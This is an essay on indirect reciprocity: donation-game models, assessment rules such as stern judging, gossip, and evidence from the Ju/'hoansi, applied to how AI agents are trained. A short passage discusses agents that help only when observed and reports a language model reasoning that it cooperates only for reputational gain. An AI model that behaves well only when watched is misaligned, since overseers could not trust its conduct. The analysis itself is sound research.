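# Reputation and Indirect Reciprocity in Human Evolution and in AI Training

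## Reputation, indirect reciprocity and how AI agents are trained

Indirect reciprocity is one way that helping strangers can benefit the helper. Someone who helps others gains a good reputation, and people who hear of it help that person in turn. Biologists and social scientists have long studied it as a possible explanation of human cooperation, and AI researchers now study whether software agents can learn to cooperate in the same way. A broader question is whether growing up among people who talk about one another gave humans traits that AI agents, which mostly learn in quite different conditions, do not have.

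If a villager borrows a neighbour's ox, works it lame and denies everything, the neighbour tells others, and soon people who had no part in the quarrel stop lending him their tools. Now suppose a software agent learning a trading game accepts payment, delivers nothing and scores the points. The game then resets, and the next opponent has no record of the last game and no way to tell this agent from any other. The agent may learn a lot from the exchange, but not that cheating one partner can make others refuse to deal with it.

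The villager is imaginary, but the chain of events is ordinary. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) sent 309 Dutch adults four short surveys a day for ten days and collected 5,284 reports of gossip, meaning information passed on about someone absent. Hearers mostly believed the gossip, rating 63 per cent of it "definitely true", and changed their opinion of the person. When their opinion improved, they were more willing to help the person and less inclined to avoid them. Only 14.8 per cent of the reports concerned a broken norm, so most of the gossip was not about cheats. The surveys recorded what hearers intended to do, but the researchers did not check whether they did it.

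### The donation game

Researchers model the villager's situation as a simple game. One player, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. If c is 1 and b is 5, a donor who helps ("cooperates") loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. If the donor refuses ("defects"), neither player gains or loses anything. If the choice has no further consequences, the donor does better by refusing.

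Suppose instead that two players each take one turn as donor. If both help, each finishes with 4, and if both refuse, each finishes with 0. If only one helps, that player loses 1 and the other gains 5. Each player therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both helped than if both refused. Situations with this structure are called social dilemmas, and the two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma.

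Later consequences can make helping worthwhile. Direct reciprocity requires only that the same two parties meet again and remember what happened. I help you because you helped me, and if you refuse today, I can refuse tomorrow. Indirect reciprocity doesn't require a second meeting. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) summarises it as "I help you and somebody else helps me". For example, Anna helps Ben, Carla hears about it, and Carla later helps Anna. This works only if information about Anna's conduct reaches Carla and Anna is identifiable, meaning that Carla can recognise her as the person who helped Ben. An agent is anonymous if others cannot recognise it from one encounter to the next, so they cannot take its past conduct into account.

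Anna's reputation is what others believe about her past conduct and use when deciding how to treat her. These beliefs can be wrong, and Carla's can differ from Dan's. Gossip is evaluative information about an absent party that one agent passes to another. Gossip need not lead to repayment in kind. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* distinguishes indirect reciprocity from partner choice, in which people with a good name benefit because others choose to work with them.

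Observers also need an assessment rule, which determines whether an action they have seen gives someone a good or bad reputation. For example, if Anna refuses to help Dan, a notorious cheat, the rule determines whether her refusal counts as mean or just. Modellers often call this rule a "social norm", though a rule for scoring actions in a two-move game is much simpler than a norm in the ordinary sense, which is a community's shared classification of conduct as permitted or forbidden, backed by sanctions. Whether a good reputation is worth what the donor gives up to earn it depends on the assessment rule, how widely information travels and how much later help is worth to the donor. Mathematical models can state these conditions exactly.

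### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, without being told which action was right. It follows a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation it may observe. After an action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with better results become more likely. Designers sometimes add an intrinsic reward, a term that does not come from the environment, such as a bonus for exploring.

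Training is often divided into episodes. An episode, such as one game of chess, runs from a starting position to an end, and then the environment resets. The learner gets credit only for rewards within the episode. If the trading agent's victims warn everyone else only after the reset, the warning has no effect on what the agent learns.

Within an episode, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. A reward two steps away counts γ² as much, and so on. If an agent in the donation game must give up 1 now to secure a benefit of 5 one step later, it should do so when γ is 0.99, because the benefit counts as 4.95. When γ is 0.1, the benefit counts as only 0.5, so the agent should keep its 1, even though nothing about the other players has changed.

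The agent also needs an opponent, and the most readily available one is often itself. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did when it taught itself the board game Go from scratch. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, covers this case at length. Reputation would serve no purpose in Go, because one player's win is the other's loss, which leaves no help to give or withhold. The lack of a reputation system is an omission only where the agents could gain by cooperating.

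Even in an environment that does contain reputations, the lesson reaches the learner by a long road. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trace it for a donation game with gossip. The agent acts toward one partner, who sends out a signal about the act. The signal alters the agent's reputation, later partners treat the agent differently, and only then does its reward change. Connecting that reward to the original act is what they call the influence attribution problem. (The villager has it easier. Sooner or later somebody will tell him why he cannot borrow a plough.)

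### Selection and learning

Selection and learning can both make cheating rarer, and they are easily confused. Selection changes which dispositions exist in a population. Cheats who raise fewer children or attract fewer imitators become less common, even if no individual cheat reforms. Learning changes one agent's behaviour through its own rewards, as when a cheat loses his loans and stops cheating.

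Evolutionary game theory does not draw a sharp line between inheritance and learning. Nowak and Sigmund describe successful strategies as spreading by inheritance, imitation or learning. This is fine for some purposes, and the equations for the two processes can even take the same form. But Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a mechanism's success under reproduction or imitation does not show that individuals can learn to cooperate from their own experience.

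Their example is tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, which is a famous success of evolutionary models of direct reciprocity. Two reinforcement learners in a repeated donation game will not settle on it, because a learner facing a tit-for-tat partner does better by always cooperating if its discount factor exceeds c/b (0.2 with the numbers above) and by always defecting if the factor is lower.

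Training selects for traits in one sense. The algorithm strengthens patterns of computation inside a single network that contributed to rewarded behaviour, at the expense of those that did not. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* states the general principle that we should expect AIs to have cognitive patterns that lead to behaviour that causes those same patterns to be selected. The patterns are selected by their results, but they have no parents or offspring. Some methods are closer to evolution because they keep a population of policies, discard the low scorers and vary the rest.

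Humans are a more complicated case because their learning builds on what natural selection produced. Selection may have made people find approval pleasant, and each child then learns whatever wins approval in her village. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports the learning part of this account, arguing that from early in human history, approval and disapproval transmitted norms by acting as reinforcement and punishment. If both parts are right, selection supplied something closer to a reward than to a policy.

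In AI training, the designers define the reward. "Adding reputation" to an agent's training could therefore mean putting the agent in a world where a bad reputation earns it less of the ordinary reward, or rewarding the agent directly for being well regarded. These two approaches may not have the same result.

### Strategy and concern

Suppose a donor pays 1 to help a stranger while three onlookers watch. The onlookers would see the same act under either of two explanations. One is that the donor has a reputation-sensitive strategy, which means behaving well only when being seen to do so brings a benefit. This donor has worked out that the onlookers will be able to help later, and would have kept the money if no one were watching. The other is that the donor has a concern for reputation, which is a motive to be well regarded, or to keep norms, that persists even when no benefit depends on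 it. This donor would have been ashamed to refuse, and would have paid even if no one were watching.

Nowak and Sigmund similarly observe that players who help merely to keep their own score high have vastly different intentions from altruists who care about the other player's interests, but the effect is the same. Likewise, if two motives lead to identical actions throughout training, a reward based on behaviour does not favour either.

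*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study in which language models play donation games and gossip about each other, reports an unusually plain statement of the strategy. A DeepSeek model playing as donor with a discount factor of 0.99 cooperated, and wrote that defecting would gain it 1 immediately but give it a bad reputation, cutting what it later received from 5 to 0 per round. Such written reflections are an imperfect guide to what produced an action, but taken at face value, this one gives no reason to cooperate when no future rounds remain.

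The concern is comparable to a drive that Steven Byrnes calls Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. His hypothesis about the brain is that a person feels good when a friend likes what she is doing, and that the feeling then spreads to times when the friend is absent and she only imagines the friend's opinion. In his account, this leads people to seek credit, avoid blame, and take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. Experiments are needed to show what people actually do when they believe they are unobserved.

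*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes how a concern for a good reputation may lead people to help those they are unlikely to meet again. In that model, a good reputation still brings help from others, so the "concern" could be purely strategic.

Selection may favour the concern, even though it leads people to help when nobody is watching, because people sometimes misjudge whether they are alone. If refusing in secret saves 1 unit each time and being found out forfeits a single later benefit of 5, a player who wrongly believes nobody is watching more than one time in five loses on average by refusing. If the whole village shuns the player afterwards, a much lower error rate is enough to make refusing a net loss. People who are motivated to help whether or not anyone is watching avoid those mistakes. Similar reasoning could apply to a learning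 agent, provided its environment makes observers hard to detect.

An obvious test is to remove the reputational benefit of helping, by making the act secret or the round the last one, and see whether the agent still helps. An agent with a reputation-sensitive strategy should stop. But continued helping does not prove concern for others. If the agent was observed in every round of training, it may keep helping when unobserved because its policy never had to account for the absence of observers.

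### Four claims

The contrast between the villager and the trading agent suggests a thesis about what AI training leaves out. The thesis combines four claims that need different evidence.

1. Reputational pressure shaped human social cognition, including concern for one's good name and for norms.
2. Most AI training lacks that pressure.
3. Agents that learn without it lack the resulting traits.
4. Adding it would produce them.

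Claim 1 is about history, which nobody can rerun, so the evidence is indirect. The biologist Richard Alexander put indirect reciprocity at the foundation of human morality. Mathematical models can show that selection could have worked that way, and observations of small societies, apes and children provide evidence about whether it did. Experiments can show how much people today still respond to being identifiable. The human capacity for norms could also have had several causes at once.

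Claim 2 should be easy to check, since anyone with access to a training environment can see whether agents can recognise one another, whether news of their conduct reaches third parties, and whether the consequences arrive before the episode ends. Geng and colleagues state without qualification that the interaction patterns behind reciprocity are absent in artificial multi-agent systems, but they say so in passing and give no count.

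Supporting Claim 3 requires testing the agents themselves, and then some reason to think that a lack of reputational pressure caused any shortcomings the tests find. An agent might instead cheat because its reward was badly chosen or because its episodes were short. Language models are especially difficult to assess because, before any reinforcement learning, developers train them on an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it by or about people who care what others think of them. A model could learn the traits, or a good imitation of them, from that text without ever having had a reputation itself.

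Claim 4 can be tested directly by training agents with and without reputations, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how much they cooperate. If the agents with reputations cooperate more, that is evidence that they learned a strategy. Evidence of a concern would have to come from what they do after the experimenter removes the payoff.

One claim can also be true while another is false. Reputation might have shaped human minds by acting on inborn drives over thousands of generations. If so, an agent learning under a fixed reward might pick up the strategy without ever acquiring the concern, and claim 1 would be true but claim 4 at best half true. Or reputational training might work on machines even if claim 1 is wrong about human history.

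## Mathematical models of when reputation sustains cooperation

Whether the benefit of a good reputation outweighs what the helper gives up depends partly on how often later partners have heard of it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, calculated how often is enough. In their model, each player's image score starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A strategy is a threshold, k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Strategies range from helping everybody, when k is very low, to helping nobody, when k is above any possible score.

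They simulated 100 such players with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Players met in random pairs, about 2.5 times each per generation, and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The first generation had a random mix of thresholds. By generation 166 every player had k = 0, meaning they helped anyone whose score was not negative, including newcomers. Players almost never met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity cannot explain the result.

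### How often the news must travel

In that simulation everyone knows everyone's score. Nowak and Sigmund also analyze the case where a donor knows the recipient's reputation only with probability q. To keep the algebra short, they make a player's reputation either good, if she helped on her last turn as donor, or bad, if she refused. They compare discriminators, who help anyone they do not know to be bad, with defectors, who never help.

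In a large population of discriminators with one defector, each player is a donor about as often as a recipient over many rounds. We can therefore compare the two strategies' payoffs over one turn in each role.

1. As a donor, a discriminator pays c, because nearly everyone she meets is good and she gives strangers the benefit of the doubt.
2. As a recipient she gets b, because her own record is good. Her total is b − c.
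3. As a donor, the defector pays nothing.
4. As a recipient, he gets nothing from a donor who knows his record (probability q) and b from a donor who does not (probability 1 − q). His total is (1 − q)b.
5. The discriminator does better if b − c is greater than (1 − q)b, which simplifies to qb > c, or q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, donors must know more than one reputation in five. If they know half, the discriminator gets 4 and the defector 2.5. If they know only a tenth, the defector gets 4.5, which beats the discriminator's 4. The formula resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives spreads if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b, but it replaces relatedness with the probability of knowing a reputation.

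The comparison leaves out the help that a defector gets from everyone before his first turn as donor, while his record is still clean. Discriminators can therefore resist defectors only if the average number of rounds in a generation exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is about 2.3 rounds when q is 0.5 and 9 rounds when q is 0.25.

The model also assumes that discriminators are already common. If they are rare, few donors care about a bad reputation, so having one does little harm. In Nowak and Sigmund's equations, when generations are long and q is 0.5, defectors win if the share of discriminators is below c/(bq), which is 40 per cent. The model therefore explains how reputation sustains cooperation better than it explains how cooperation started.

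Cooperation in the model also doesn't last. When Nowak and Sigmund let one child in a thousand adopt a random strategy, the population cycled between cooperation and defection. In a population without defectors, people who help everybody do just as well as discriminators, so their numbers can rise by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and spread, until discriminators recover and drive the defectors out. Cooperation was also less common in larger groups. When about ten random bystanders saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100, because ten witnesses are a smaller share of a larger group.

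### Why refusing a cheat is expensive

These models use image scoring as their assessment rule, which counts helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient is. Nowak and Sigmund mention in passing that a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer lowers her own score. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, saw that this undermines the strategy. They argued that using image scoring would not be in an individual's interest, although it had done well in simulations of one small, isolated group.

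Suppose Anna, who has a good name, meets Dan, the notorious cheat. Again b is 5, c is 1 and donors know half of all reputations. Anna can expect to be a recipient once before her next turn as donor. If she refuses Dan, she loses nothing now but gets a bad name, so she can expect 2.5 from her next donor. If she helps him, she loses 1 but keeps her good name and can expect 5, for a net gain of 4. She therefore does better by helping Dan, and the same is true of any other recipient, so she has no reason to ask about a recipient's record.

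But if everyone reasons like Anna, nobody refuses to help Dan, and his bad reputation does him no harm. Nowak and Sigmund had simulated players who looked only at their own scores, and those players helped in fewer than one encounter in a thousand.

Mistakes make things worse. Say Ben means to help Carla but his harvest fails. Ben now has a bad name, the next donor refuses him and gets a bad name for it, and somebody then refuses her. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a bad image under this rule as contagious. Suppose all players are discriminators who know every reputation, and 5 per cent of intended help fails. A donor then finishes her turn with a good name only if her recipient had one and her help succeeded, so each round of turns leaves 95 per cent as many good names as before. After ten turns 60 per cent of players still have a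 good name, and after fifty only 8 per cent. (Ignorance slows the damage, because donors help when they have heard nothing. If they know only half of all reputations, about 90 per cent of players have a good name in the long run. Anna still gains by helping Dan, though.)

Panchanathan and Boyd concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that once players make errors, image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity, but a strategy based on "standing" can. Under this strategy, it is wrong to refuse to help a person in good standing but not to refuse a cheat. Observers therefore need to know whom a player refused, not just that they refused.

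### The leading eight and stern judging

An observer might consider whether the donor helped and whether the donor and the recipient each had a good or bad reputation beforehand. That makes eight possible cases. An assessment rule gives each case a verdict of good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. There are also 16 ways for a donor to act on her own and the recipient's reputations. The theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the combinations and found eight, now known as the leading eight, that produce nearly full cooperation and are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone uses one of them, a rare newcomer who acts differently does worse.

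The table in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* shows what the eight norms share. A donor who helps a good recipient always gets a good reputation, even if hers was bad before, and a donor who refuses a good recipient always gets a bad one. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps her good reputation. The norms differ only in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient. Each of these three judgments can be either good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms.

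Image scoring is not one of the eight because it gives Anna a bad reputation for refusing Dan. Two of the eight, stern judging and simple standing, do not depend on the donor's earlier reputation, so each can be defined in four lines. The table compares these two with image scoring and a harsher rule called shunning, using the definitions in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*.

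| What the donor does | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Helps a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Under stern judging, if everyone knows and agrees on every reputation, a good reputation is worth exactly b, the benefit of one extra act of help, which is 5 here. If Anna refuses to help Dan, she loses nothing and gets a good reputation. If she helps him, she loses 1 and gets a bad one. If she meets Carla, who is good, she loses 1 by helping but gets a good reputation. In both cases, the selfish choice also earns Anna a good reputation.

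Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between assessment rules in 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own rule. People copied successful members of their tribe, and when two tribes clashed, the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging prevailed for a range of benefits and several kinds of conflict. They attribute its success to always giving the donor exactly one good move and one bad one, and to letting a single good move restore a lost reputation.

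They also see support in online marketplaces, where publishing a seller's whole history does no more for cooperation than publishing only the latest rating. This is evidence that simple reputations can work, but it is little evidence for stern judging, which would also require a seller's rating to depend on the buyer's reputation.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calculates how much error stern judging can withstand. If the only errors are wrong verdicts, which occur with probability μ, stern judging is stable as long as b/c exceeds 1/(1 − 2μ). With b = 5 and c = 1, almost 40 per cent of verdicts can be wrong, although at that error rate only about 60 per cent of people have a good reputation at any moment. Simple standing withstands the same amount of error, so stern judging's success in simulations must have another cause, perhaps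 that people who deviate from it lose more.

### When people disagree about who is good

All these results assume that everyone holds the same opinion of each person, even when that opinion is mistaken, whereas real villagers have their own opinions. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that this assumption in effect creates a central authority that watches the whole population and assigns the labels.

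*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models a population of 50 players, each with a private list of who is good and who is bad. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by c = 1 and raised the recipient's by b = 5. Each bystander saw an act with 90 per cent probability and misread it 5 per cent of the time. The leading eight strategies were tested one at a time, each against both unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Players tended to copy whoever earned more.

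Over the long run, defectors made up 100.0 per cent of the population against stern judging and 99.4 per cent against simple standing. This is a harder test than resisting a single rare newcomer, but the error rate was also far below the 40 per cent that stern judging can survive when everyone agrees.

Under stern judging, a single misreading can lead to disagreements about several people. Suppose everyone thinks well of everyone, except that Anna mistook Erik's help for a refusal and now thinks he is bad. She refuses to help him, as stern judging requires. Everyone else thinks Erik is good, so those who see her refuse decide that Anna is bad. Ben is one of them, and he later refuses to help Anna. Fiona didn't see Anna refuse Erik, so she still thinks Anna is good and concludes that Ben is bad.

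Stern judging is especially vulnerable to disagreement because two observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether or not she helps. Under simple standing, they disagree about her only if she refuses. Hilbe and colleagues found that players using stern judging eventually had random opinions of everyone. When opinions are random, a donor can't improve her reputation by helping, so she has no reason to do it.

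Simple standing is weak in a different way, because defectors can earn good reputations by refusing to help each other. Players who use it approve of anyone who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation. In a population with equal numbers of simple-standing players, helpers and defectors, the simple-standing players rated 31 per cent of the defectors as good.

Consistent standing, another of the leading eight, did much better and made up 89.1 per cent of the population. It differs from stern judging only when donor and recipient are both bad. In that case, refusing to help earns the donor a good reputation under stern judging, but only helping does so under consistent standing, so defectors who refuse each other stay bad. Even so, cooperation rarely rose above 65 per cent. The two other rules that sustained any cooperation each made up less than a third of the population.

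### Getting opinions to line up

Making people agree can repair the damage. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) cites a proof that no cooperative assessment rule is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent, and work by Kawakatsu and colleagues on how much gossip is needed to bring opinions close enough together for cooperation. Gossip can also spread a false opinion, but under stern judging a shared mistake does less harm than a private one. If the whole village wrongly thinks Erik is bad, everyone who refuses to help him keeps a good name, and Erik can regain his good name the next time he helps someone good.

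A society could also leave the judging to a public institution. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models one that broadcasts its verdicts to everyone. If everyone accepts them, an institution of the right size and strictness can support at least as much cooperation as stern judging does. This holds under any of the usual assessment rules, including image scoring and shunning, which otherwise seldom get cooperation above 50 per cent. The difficulty is then getting people to trust the institution.

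Other repairs leave opinions private and change how people form them. For example, *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* proposes judging a donor only when the recipient is good, and otherwise leaving the donor's reputation unchanged. This rule, called staying, is one of the leading eight and withstands public errors better than the other seven, but it made up only 24.4 per cent of Hilbe and colleagues' population when opinions were private.

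Players can also rate each other on a scale with more than two grades. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* studies players who keep a numerical score for each person and help those who score above a threshold. Misreading one act changes a person's score by only one step, which often leaves them on the same side of the threshold, so the error does not spread.

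*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputations and the amount of help vary continuously. In this model, missing information mostly changes how quickly a population settles, and the requirement that q exceed c/b no longer decides the outcome. The outcome depends more on how strongly people respond. If observers hardly change their opinions after seeing an act, or donors hardly change how much they help after hearing about one, cooperation needs a larger benefit relative to its cost. This result covers only small departures from a population that already cooperates, so it does not replace the earlier condition.

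### How long the game lasts and who is watching

Evolutionary models show which strategies spread. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* instead examines what perfectly rational, selfish players would do in a donation game where players alternate between donor and recipient and never meet the same partner twice. It finds subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by switching at any point, whatever has happened so far.

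If everyone knows when the game will end, everyone defects from the start, even if every act is public. In a ten-round game, the donor in round ten refuses to help because there are no later rounds in which a good reputation could benefit her. The donor in round nine knows that the next donor will refuse whatever she does, so she refuses too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one.

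If the game never ends but only the recipient sees what the donor did, everyone still defects, because the recipient will never meet that donor again and nobody else knows what happened. This proof depends on an endless supply of new partners. In a small, closed village, people who have been cheated might start refusing to help anyone, and the refusals could eventually reach the cheat even without gossip.

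If the game never ends and everyone sees every act, cooperation becomes possible. Suppose players help until someone refuses, after which nobody ever helps again. A donor who helps now pays c, gets b next round, pays c the round after, and so on. With the discount factor γ, the total is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets 0 from then on, so helping is at least as good as refusing if γ is at least c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. A donor who helps can expect to gain about 198 units if γ = 0.99 and to lose about half a unit if γ = 0.1.

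Gossip can replace public observation. If recipients truthfully announce what donors did, the threshold is again c/b, provided reputations follow the standing rule that a recipient with a bad name cannot damage a donor who refuses them. The proof omits this rule, so it has the same flaw as image scoring. In the strategy it uses, players refuse to help anyone who has ever been reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal. Suppose Anna has a clean record and meets Dan, who does not. Under the strategy, she refuses him, he truthfully reports it, and nobody helps her again. At γ = 0.99 she would lose about 198 in payoff by following the strategy, so she should help Dan instead, which means the strategies are not an equilibrium.

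Even when γ is high enough, everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, because if nobody acts on gossip, no single player gains by starting to. The result therefore shows that selfish players could sustain cooperation, but not that they would reach it. Agents that learn by trial and error face further obstacles.

### Why anyone would gossip

In that equilibrium, a recipient's payoff is the same whether she reports honestly, lies or stays silent. So she has no reason to lie, but also no reason to make an effort to be accurate. In real life, gossiping usually has some downside for the gossiper. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* notes that gossip is an easy way to punish someone, but the gossiper runs a risk if the target finds out who talked.

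In *Explaining the Evolution of Gossip*, Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024) offer a self-interested reason for gossiping. Agents in their simulation differ in whether they gossip and in how they treat partners. Gossip spreads reputations, which makes it worthwhile for agents to take reputations into account. Agents who expect others to do this then treat gossipers better, because a gossiper will tell others how she was treated. Gossipers therefore get more cooperation than agents who keep quiet, and gossiping spreads until about 90 per cent of agents do it. This advantage depends on agents knowing who gossips, because someone who gossips in secret helps to spread reputations but gives nobody a special reason to treat her well.

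The simulations in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* suggest that gossip increases cooperation only slightly, and only in groups whose members are already inclined to cooperate and gossip for the good of the group. They did not test whether evolution would preserve that kind of gossip.

Lies can also make gossip useless. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. Players tended to ignore outside information when it became unreliable.

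### A checklist

Between them, these models identify five things that an environment needs before reputation can make helping pay.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable agents | Later partners can tell that this is the agent they heard about | A cheat returns under a new name and gets the benefit of the doubt |
| Observers | Someone sees the act and can judge it, which includes knowing whom the donor refused | Nobody learns of refusals, or honest donors get bad names for refusing cheats |
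| Transmission | News reaches enough later partners, and they roughly agree on what it means | The defector earns more, or disagreements spread until names mean nothing |
| Future encounters | The agent expects to need help later, cares enough about it and does not know which round is the last | Refusing pays in the last round, and so in every round before it |
| Consequences | Partners treat agents with good and bad names differently | A good name brings no benefit |

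The last condition is easy to overlook. As Sigmund (2012) remarks, people would have little reason to strive for a good image if everyone were treated the same.

Cooperation can fail even when each step in the spread of reputation usually works. Suppose a donor who refuses to help loses her next benefit only if someone sees the refusal, the news reaches her next partner, he recognises her and he acts on what he heard. If these four events are independent, helping is the better choice only when the product of their probabilities and the discount factor exceeds c/b. With b = 5, c = 1 and hardly any discounting, probabilities of 70 per cent each give 0.24, just above the required 0.2. At 65 per cent each, they give 0.18, and the donor does better by refusing.

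An environment can meet all five conditions and still have no cooperation. Discriminators may be too rare to sustain it, or everyone may be defecting and expect everyone else to keep defecting.

### What the models leave out

The players in these models have no motives, so we can't infer whether selection gave humans a concern for reputation or just a reputation-sensitive strategy from a model in which discriminators win.

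The models also don't usually explain where the assessment rule came from. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) notes that the standard models impose the same rule on everyone, although experiments show that people's rules vary. Pacheco and colleagues let rules compete between tribes, but they set aside how each inhabitant acquired the tribe's rule and suggest that it might be through education. Yet learning which refusals are justified is a large part of what a child growing up in the village has to do. Evidence is also mixed on whether people see refusing to help a cheat as justified, which all of the leading eight require.

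Nowak and Sigmund suggest that keeping track of everyone's status was probably a major force in shaping human intelligence. The model can't test this because its players have no intelligence. Nowak and Sigmund also excluded direct reciprocity to study indirect reciprocity by itself, while acknowledging that the two occur together in human communities. The model shows that reputation could have sustained cooperation without repeated meetings, but it gives no estimate of how much of our ancestors' cooperation depended on reputation and how much on direct reciprocity.

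## Observations of small societies, other animals and children

Richard Alexander argued that reputation sustained cooperation among early humans. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he described moral systems as systems of indirect reciprocity, in which people continually assess one another as possible partners and act accordingly. If he was right, people who cared what others thought of them would have had an advantage over those who did not.

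Monkeys and apes maintain alliances by grooming, or picking through one another's fur, but an animal can groom only one partner at a time. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar suggested that language took over this role when human groups grew too large for grooming, because a speaker can keep several listeners company at once and spread news about people who are not there. More broadly, he proposed in his social brain hypothesis that our ancestors evolved such a large neocortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly because alliances and rivalries in large groups were hard to track.

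Both proposals concern the distant past, but they have consequences that researchers can check today, starting with what people talk about.

### What people talk about

Dunbar, Marriott and Duncan (1997), in *Human conversational behavior*, listened in on 45 conversations in public places and noted the topic every 30 seconds. Social topics took up about two-thirds of the time. This figure became well known, but most of the speakers were students in two university cafeterias, and a single listener at each place decided what each remark was about.

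Szala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2025), in *How much conversation content is actually social*, repeated the exercise with 535 recorded Polish conversations and two annotators for every line, and put the social share at roughly 85 per cent. An earlier pilot study on parts of the same collection had given 50.9 per cent, mainly because it did not count talk about the speaker's own experiences. In the larger study, the researchers defined "social" so broadly that a remark about the Pope wearing white counts. They also dropped the lines on which their annotators disagreed, more than a quarter of the total.

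Indirect reciprocity depends on talk about absent people whom the listener might one day deal with. Such talk was also common, making up 45 per cent of the words spoken by people aged 25 to 29, for example. Much of it may not judge anyone, but ordinary conversation plainly carries enough information about third parties for reputations to circulate. It is harder to tell from recordings whether anything happens to the people discussed, so it helps to have an observer living in the village.

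### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed notes on 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, who live in the Kalahari in Botswana and Namibia. About half the conversations took place in 1974 and half in 1996–1997. Wiessner wrote down everything people talked about during set blocks of time, then followed what happened over the next days, weeks or months. The Ju/'hoansi got at least 90 per cent of their subsistence from hunting and gathering in the 1970s, but only about 30 per cent by the 1990s. The topics of complaint changed between the two periods, but who criticised whom, and with what result, stayed much the same.

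People criticised someone in 171 of the conversations and praised someone in 22, and they praised generosity only once. Wiessner argues that praise threatens equality, because thanking a man for meat implies that he has done you a favour, and a favour creates a debt. This fits a little awkwardly with models in which each act of help raises the helper's public score, though the Ju/'hoansi may well have noticed who was generous without saying so.

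In 69 per cent of cases, they criticised the offender when he or she was present or within earshot. In another 21 per cent, close relatives were there and would obviously pass the criticism on. In the remaining 10 per cent, neither was present, and the critics were usually gathering support for a later confrontation. News spread easily within a camp of 20 to 40 people but seldom went further. Other camps heard mainly about violence and sexual misconduct, along with entertaining stories of drunks and show-offs being put in their place.

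Wiessner recorded the outcome of every case, and separated complaints by individuals from those in which three or more people joined.

| Outcome | Complaints by individuals | Criticism by groups |
|---|---|---|
| Target heard it and gave no visible response | 27 | 39 |
| Group opinion turned against the target | 0 | 44 |
| Target made amends or considered it | 4 | 18 |
| Others told the critic to stop | 4 | 8 |
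| Target argued back | 6 | 2 |
| Somebody left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 |
| People refused to share or interact | 0 | 5 |
| Violence | 1 | 4 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 128 |

Complaints usually got a visible response if several people made them, but not if only one person did. Wiessner estimates that about a third of the complaints that met with silence still led to some change in behaviour. People accused one respected cattle owner of showing off and failing to share meat. He listened to a great deal of criticism without a word, then observed that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave the meat away.

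Exclusion was rare and usually reversible. One of the best hunters in the area went into exile in the nearby hills after a campaign of slander by people who believed he had committed incest. Close relatives continued to visit and live with him, and by 1996 he was again a respected member of the community. In another case, a village agreed not to share with a family whose mother drank and was promiscuous, and asked Wiessner to give them nothing. The family moved away. When the mother died a few years later, the village took the father and children back.

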